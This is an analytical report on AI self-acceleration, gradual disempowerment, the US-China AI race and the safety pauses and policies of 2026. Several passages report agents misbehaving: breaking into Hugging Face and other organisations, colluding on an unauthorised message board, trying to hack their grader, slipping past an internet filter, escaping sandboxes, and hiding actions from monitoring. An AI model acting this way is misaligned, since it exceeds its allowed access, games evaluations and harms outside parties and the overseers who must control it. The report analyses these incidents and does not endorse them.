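
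Labour's actual share is probably much lower. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the share they spend on an input indicates how much it contributes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, and another that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. However, better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. That would help a lot if small experiments were informative, but much less if researchers had to test their ideas on the largest models. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

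### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists that includes two METR researchers, ask when an acceleration would be self-sustaining. They mean that AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
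- **The effect of algorithms on capability** is about 6.5 on Epoch's index. This means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points.
- **The effect of capability on research** is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity. Nobody has measured this well.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Its best model gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came with those 16 points, that is about 9% per point. The engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to pass the threshold.

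This suggests that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but the margin is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when later stages of training are included. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below 9%. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

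An acceleration could also be narrow. AI may improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at work that requires judgement. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That is impressive evidence of progress on checkable work, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at a different kind of work. The acceleration could also come in spurts. If training a model involves two costly processes and AI can improve only one of them, progress will speed up only until the other accounts for nearly all of the cost.

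In the newest measurement, from November, METR found a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic. Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration two months earlier, and METR's margin of error is wide enough that Anthropic could still be right. Even a twofold speedup wouldn't show that AI progress had become self-sustaining. For that, progress would have to keep getting faster with staff and compute held constant, and Anthropic's fast-growing revenue pays for a lot of both. Naam attributes much of the visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals, whereas Lifland and colleagues attribute it to AI itself.

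The general trend doesn't show which of these explanations is right. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, and that a self-amplifying process can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. In the model, an industry's improvement can become self-sustaining even if no single company's does, because companies benefit from one another's improvements. Suppose a 1% improvement at one of three companies speeds up further improvement by 0.5% there and by 0.3% at each of the other two. The total is 1.1%, which is more than the original 1%, so improvement is self-sustaining. If one company stops, the total for the other two is only 0.8%, and improvement is no longer self-sustaining. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one company's restraint could matter more than its share of the industry suggests.

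Forecasters disagree about how likely a self-sustaining acceleration is within the next few years. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. A paper by 22 researchers on a possible intelligence explosion, which the Brazilian magazine Exame covered in September, includes tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because research could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or experiments become the bottleneck.

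### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose control of AI even without an intelligence explosion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason to serve people weakens.

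Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how this could happen in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, officials hand government work to AI until the state runs efficiently with little say from citizens. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in the others. For example, workers who are no longer needed can't gain anything by striking and have less money to spend on politics. No AI system has to rebel, and each step may benefit the person who takes it. Under the room-for-choice test, actions that are feasible today gradually stop being feasible.

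Jedlička objects that such scenarios are a new form of technological determinism. In them, every feedback loop makes the danger worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that real people notice what is happening and organise against it. They also act on what they expect, as when bank customers who fear a collapse withdraw their money and so cause one. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

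Some people are already resisting. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is about an eighth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds even if people resist, as long as resistance becomes less effective over time, which is plausible if people's bargaining power comes mainly from their work. Jedlička gives good reasons to think that gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable, but he doesn't show that opponents would win. If Kulveit and colleagues and Jedlička are both partly right, opposition will achieve most while employers and governments still depend on people.

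### Where people still decide

Anthropic wrote in June that AI was not yet fully improving itself and would not inevitably reach that point. The Decoder describes three futures the company considered. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, people keep setting the direction, but AI does so much of the work that a company of 100 people could do the work of one with 10,000 or more. In the third, AI builds its own successors without people. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path.

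There is strong public evidence that AI does much of the work of AI development, but weak evidence that it sets the direction and even weaker evidence that people can't stop the process. The table lists four kinds of decision and what would show that people no longer controlled them.

| Decision | Who makes it now | What would show that people had lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | Researchers and managers, with growing advice from AI | They approve nearly every AI proposal and miss errors that colleagues plant as a test |
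| Compute | Boards, investors and the staff who allocate chips | Agents obtain money or chips that nobody authorised |
| Release | Company executives | Copies of a model run elsewhere without the company's permission |
| Shutdown | Company staff, or a government with the legal power | Agents keep working after an order to stop, or staff can't find them all |

Control over research priorities is the easiest kind of control to lose without noticing. Human review slows Anthropic's engineers down, but it is also one of the main ways they find out what Claude has done. A company in a close race has a reason to automate that review. As AI's judgement improves, people will also have less reason to overrule it, and they could keep the formal right to decide long after they stop using it.

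The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. OpenAI had lost control of those agents for a time, but it later contained them and paused some of its training, so it could still stop.

Dario Amodei doesn't think people have lost control of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose, and he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones, and could lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario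 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add only 12 weeks. Still, a company can apply such a limit only if its staff control which models do its research.

Staff who rely on their AI agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do may also become reluctant to shut them down, even when they still can. A company could find out how dependent it is by switching off its agents for a few days at a time and recording which work its employees can still do, including checking the agents.

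## Is it already settled which company or country will lead?

If AI can speed up AI research, the first company or country to use it that way might pull ahead of everyone else. Several people have already named a winner, but they disagree about who it will be.

### Early announcements

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had recently resigned as the Pentagon's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had lost to China. "Right now, it's already a done deal; it is already over in my opinion," he said, according to Faulconbridge of Reuters. He gave America no chance of competing in 15 to 20 years. DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) adds that he thought cyber defences in some government departments were at "kindergarten level", so his complaint was partly about the government's own software. The Next Web's *Sorry former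 Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) rebutted him within days. Chaillan's forecast can't be tested until 2036 at the earliest, but evidence since then counts against his claim that the race was already over. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States.

On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported his complaint that American states might pass "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy for companies using Chinese chips. Later that day he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America". A month later, Fortune (2025) reported, he described Nvidia as "generations ahead" of China on AI chips. Nolan (2025) points out that he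 may have had a vested interest, since Nvidia wanted fewer rules at home and more sales in China.

Huang's point about energy is true but doesn't support his conclusion. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn the extra power into computing without advanced chips and memory. Qian thinks claims of a Chinese victory persist because people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities. Talent is another example. A few well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

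American officials have tended to say that the United States is ahead in the AI race, not that it has already won. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China". He concluded that every month counted, which implies that he did not consider the lead secure.

The most recent claims also differ. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. Later that autumn Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to report a small gap, but both claims could be true, because a 3% difference in test scores can take months to close.

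### Seven weeks at the top

No company has stayed ahead for long since GPT-4, which led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between then and the middle of 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

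These figures overstate the turnover among companies, because they count models, so the lead changes even when one OpenAI model overtakes another. Some of the changes may also be noise. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with a margin of error of several points on each. More accurately, a few American companies have been roughly level for two years, and none has shown it can keep the others behind.

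### How far behind is China?

The leading country has been much more stable than the leading company. But estimates of its lead vary with what researchers compare. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so some estimates compare open models with closed ones instead of China with the United States. Epoch has a separate estimate of that gap. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured it for cyberattack skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

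| Comparison | Months behind | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models and the US frontier, on Epoch's index | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Open-weight and closed models, on Epoch's index | 4 on average | From January 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, on AISI's cyber tests | 6 to 10 | Most of 2025 |
| Two Chinese open-weight models, on AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 | Models from April and June 2026 |
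| Chinese models and their Western rivals, in Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 | Late 2026 |

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. It also doesn't know whether open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

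All these gaps measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but people who worry about being overtaken want to know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates the two measures and notes that the second requires a forecast. The two differ in Epoch's figures for open-weight models, which were four months behind on the first measure and eight points behind on the index. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, they would need more than six months to gain eight points.

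Release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, the author's guess, to Epoch's average because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### Why the gap isn't larger

The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, described in ChinaTalk. The gap in spending is smaller. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a Chinese research team expects China to spend about $220 billion on AI in 2026, about a quarter of the $840 billion it expects the United States to spend. However, China's large technology companies invest only an eighth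 as much as their American counterparts.

We can convert an advantage in compute into a lead in time. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as it has recently, a company with 16 times its rival's compute is slightly more than a year ahead. The Institute for Progress gets a similar answer, 13 months, from the historical relation between compute and capability, but the measured gap is about half that.

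The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Evidence on how much this helps is scarce, and the estimate of 6.5 months relies heavily on a few published experiments. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a follower can also buy older training data cheaply, read published research and steal secrets. It estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages, instead of six or seven.

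Another reason for the small gap, according to AI Futures Project, is that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. A country's total therefore doesn't show how many chips its best developer has.

### What export controls have done

The United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In December 2024 it extended its restrictions on AI chips to the fast memory those chips need. These controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they pay about 60% more for compute than they would without the controls. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could get Chinese-made memory for only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026.

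The controls haven't kept China from building competitive models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* explains that controls burden a whole industry more than any single training run, since a country short of chips can still concentrate enough of them on one model. Chinese companies have also gotten around the rules. They smuggled chips and, in 2026, bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the legal limits. Many also rented chips in other countries, and in one case engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data.

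The US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power on 16 November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will provide a Chinese company with more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips, a tiny amount by frontier standards. Shipments of chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need a licence.

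In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports an Institute for Progress estimate that renting could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, losing that quarter would set China back by only about five or six weeks. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027, and losing all of them would set China back by about five months. These figures are rough and assume that China couldn't replace what it lost.

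Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to chips, and that data centres in the region have spare capacity. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. It is too early to attribute this gap to the November rule, because existing arrangements have a 90-day transition period, the index's method had recently changed, and American companies were also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

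### How a small lead could become permanent

Suppose a leader is L months ahead when its AI begins to do the research, and its research then goes s times as fast. The follower needs L months to reach the same point. In that time, the leader makes progress that would have taken s × L months at the ordinary speed.

| Leader's head start | Progress at s = 2 | Progress at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 3 months | 16 months |
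| 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 70 months |
| 24 months | 4 years | 20 years |

If AI sped up research tenfold, a country four months ahead could make 40 months' worth of progress before its rival's research sped up at all. That is about as long as it took to get from GPT-4 to the models of summer 2026. Nobody has measured a speedup close to tenfold. METR's figure for Anthropic was 1.9, and if AI caused all of that, a seven-month head start would yield about 13 months of progress.

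This calculation alone doesn't show that the lead would be permanent. Once the follower's research also runs ten times as fast, the follower can cover the leader's 40 months of progress in four months. It is then still four months behind in calendar time, as it was at the start. To extend its lead in calendar time, the leader would have to keep accelerating its research or use those four months to stop the follower.

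Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies close the loopholes in export controls and prevent distillation, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic would gain commercially from both policies, but the argument is reasonable, because any later speedup in AI progress would multiply the advantage of a longer head start. However, it depends on keeping followers from learning what the leader has done, and they have several ways to find out.

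A spy who stole the leading model's parameters could wipe out most of the head start in a day, provided the spy's country had enough chips to run the model. Staff can change employers and take ideas with them. Sometimes knowing that a result is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Diminishing returns would also help the follower, because the leader would be working on harder problems while the follower solved easier ones. A rival that thought it was falling behind might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

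The leader could protect its head start by keeping its best models and methods secret, since outsiders can't distill a model they can't use. ChinaTalk estimates that cutting China off from everything it learns by following would roughly double the gap. More compute for the leader, or less for the follower, would widen it further. But a company that doesn't release its newest models earns nothing from them, and outsiders can't check whether they are safe.

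### A lead on tests and a decisive lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He thought a single project was more likely to gain such an advantage if AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or weeks than if the transition took decades. In a fast transition, a project a few months ahead could finish before its nearest rival had begun.

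To dominate the world, a company or country that leads on AI benchmarks would still have to turn better software into power over rivals that have armies, factories and nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use that lead to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders chose not to try. A superintelligence might find a faster route, perhaps through cyberattacks or new weapons, but somebody would still have to build and use what it designed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports JS Denain and Anson Ho's argument that predictions of this kind often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the new technology is to build.

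A lead can be valuable even if it doesn't decide the race. After Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Defenders who find and repair flaws before rivals have a similar model are better protected, even if the lead lasts only four months.

The company with the best model may not win the most customers. A long AISI cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but many users don't need the best model. Chinese developers could supply much of the world's AI while staying months behind the frontier. So far, though, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

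### A race without a human winner

So far, winning has meant building the most capable AI first, but that AI is worth having only if somebody can control it. A September 2026 opinion piece in the Bangor Daily News expressed the opposing view in its title, *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence*. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, whichever country builds the first one loses along with everyone else.

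Invented numbers can illustrate the argument that rushing could make the United States more likely to build superintelligence first but less likely to end up controlling it. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of being first, and whoever builds superintelligence has a 50% chance of keeping control. The chance of a superintelligence under American control is then 40%. If the United States rushes, its chance of being first might rise to 90% while its chance of keeping control falls to 40%. The chance of American control then drops to 36%, and if China would be no more likely to keep control, the chance that nobody is in control rises from 50% to 60%.

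People who think control is nearly certain will reject those figures, and for them it matters a great deal who is first. Treasury Secretary Bessent seems to take both concerns seriously. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in November 2026 that the US and China would keep competing for AI supremacy, but that he expected them to share methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

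## What did companies and governments choose in 2026, and what did it change?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each twice stopped work that they could have continued, so competition did not make it impossible to slow down. But three of the four pauses ended within weeks, the fourth was due to last until January, and neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to slow down.

### A weaker promise, then real pauses

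In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the new version it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this change, from the theory of competition, is that a company that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer.

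From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

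OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic checked its records and disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

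On 19 August, the technology writer Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier looked "sort of paused". He compared it to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The apparent pause ended about two weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

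OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with software tools. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

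The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both evaluators that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

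In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns too.

### Amodei asks for a year or two

On 12 September, eight days before OpenAI's second pause began, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models are now capable enough to study, so he believes an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.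 He fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already in use. Siegler mentioned it in August, and Amodei's essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company staff. Amodei turned the idea into three steps:

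1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second is harder because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

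*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Zuckerberg disagreed three days later, implying that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The companies that agreed had endorsed a slower pace only in general terms, without accepting a date, a limit or a penalty. Anthropic itself launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

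Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had put off pre-training its next model from November until January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the delay proactive, not a response to an incident. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will recover some, but not most, of the lost time.

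Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out. He wants a law that would turn Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research into a minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Over six generations of models, as in Häggström's calculation, these waits would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could do other work while they waited.

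Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day. They proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which society would raise as safety methods improved. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that they want common standards, so that a company that takes time over safety doesn't lose out to faster rivals. Yicai's Chinese report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control. That is a striking position for a leading developer to take if superintelligence is inevitable, though the essay was only a proposal and OpenAI did not match the delay.

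### What governments did

The Trump administration refused to slow AI down. On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Signing was consistent with Trump's position, because the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and these measures don't limit the speed of AI development. In August the White House had been planning a stronger measure, vetting frontier models before their wide release, which Siegler thought would in effect slow the companies down.

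The European Union has more legal power but less reach. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict it in the European market or withdraw it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company barred from selling in Europe would lose revenue but could keep training models in the United States. That summer, however, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

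American states acted where Congress had not. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's legislators have since considered further bills. Illinois has passed an audit law, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws focus on disclosure and checking, which could make a slowdown easier to verify, but they don't impose one. Congress might still override them. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can be stricter.

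China hasn't agreed to slow down either. It has been more willing than Washington to discuss coordination. In November, Xi Jinping called on both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in making China look responsible. A government can also favour human control without accepting limits on how fast its companies develop AI.

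### The road to Shenzhen

In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

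Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent had expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Afterwards, he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, which could leave considerable room for autonomous weapons in smaller ones. He didn't explain how either side would check that the other was complying.

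The Chinese government's summary also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The new American limits on rented computing power, announced three days before the meeting, had worsened the chip dispute, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. On the day of the meeting, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

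The military agreement extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is evidence that the two governments can agree on limits while they compete. But the concession was probably easy to make, much as giving up germ weapons was, since few commanders want to hand a major operation to software they can't overrule. Nobody has tested Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause", because the United States hasn't offered to pause if China does.

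### Restraint in public, lobbying in private

Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Citing OpenAI's efforts against mandatory state audits, Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. OpenAI's Dean Ball told Axios that the company doesn't currently have such a policy and that he would prefer it to have one.

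This doesn't answer Bores's accusation that the company was fighting rules that would bind it, because a company can do that while writing excellent voluntary policies. OpenAI's call that same week for mandatory national regulation is a better defence. A company could sincerely prefer one national law to a different audit rule in every state. But it could also ask for a national law because Congress is unlikely to pass one, or because a weak one might override stricter state laws. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by backing a specific federal bill that required audits and let states set stricter rules.

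Other critics worry instead that the companies will get the rules they ask for. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. Le Pogam also thinks that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect them from competition. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller developers, which weakens the second objection but not the first.

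### Did rivals use the opening?

The table compares each pause or cancellation with what competitors launched around the same time.

| Who stopped | What it stopped | How long | Rivals' launches around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | xAI's Grok 4.6, 12 August |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations, riskier training | Several weeks | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
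| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September; Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September |
| OpenAI, autumn | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Four Gemini 4 models, mid-October to 18 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November |

The count of four Gemini models comes from Freedom Bunker, which openly mocks Amodei's plan. Other outlets do confirm that Google announced the first of the series in September.

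The launches in the last column show that rivals didn't hold back their products out of solidarity, but they can't show that any rival sped up. Claude Opus 5.5 came out two days after OpenAI's September pause began, so Anthropic must have trained it beforehand. A rival that wanted to take advantage of the pause would have moved chips and staff to its next training run, and the results would appear months later. Companies don't publish their training schedules.

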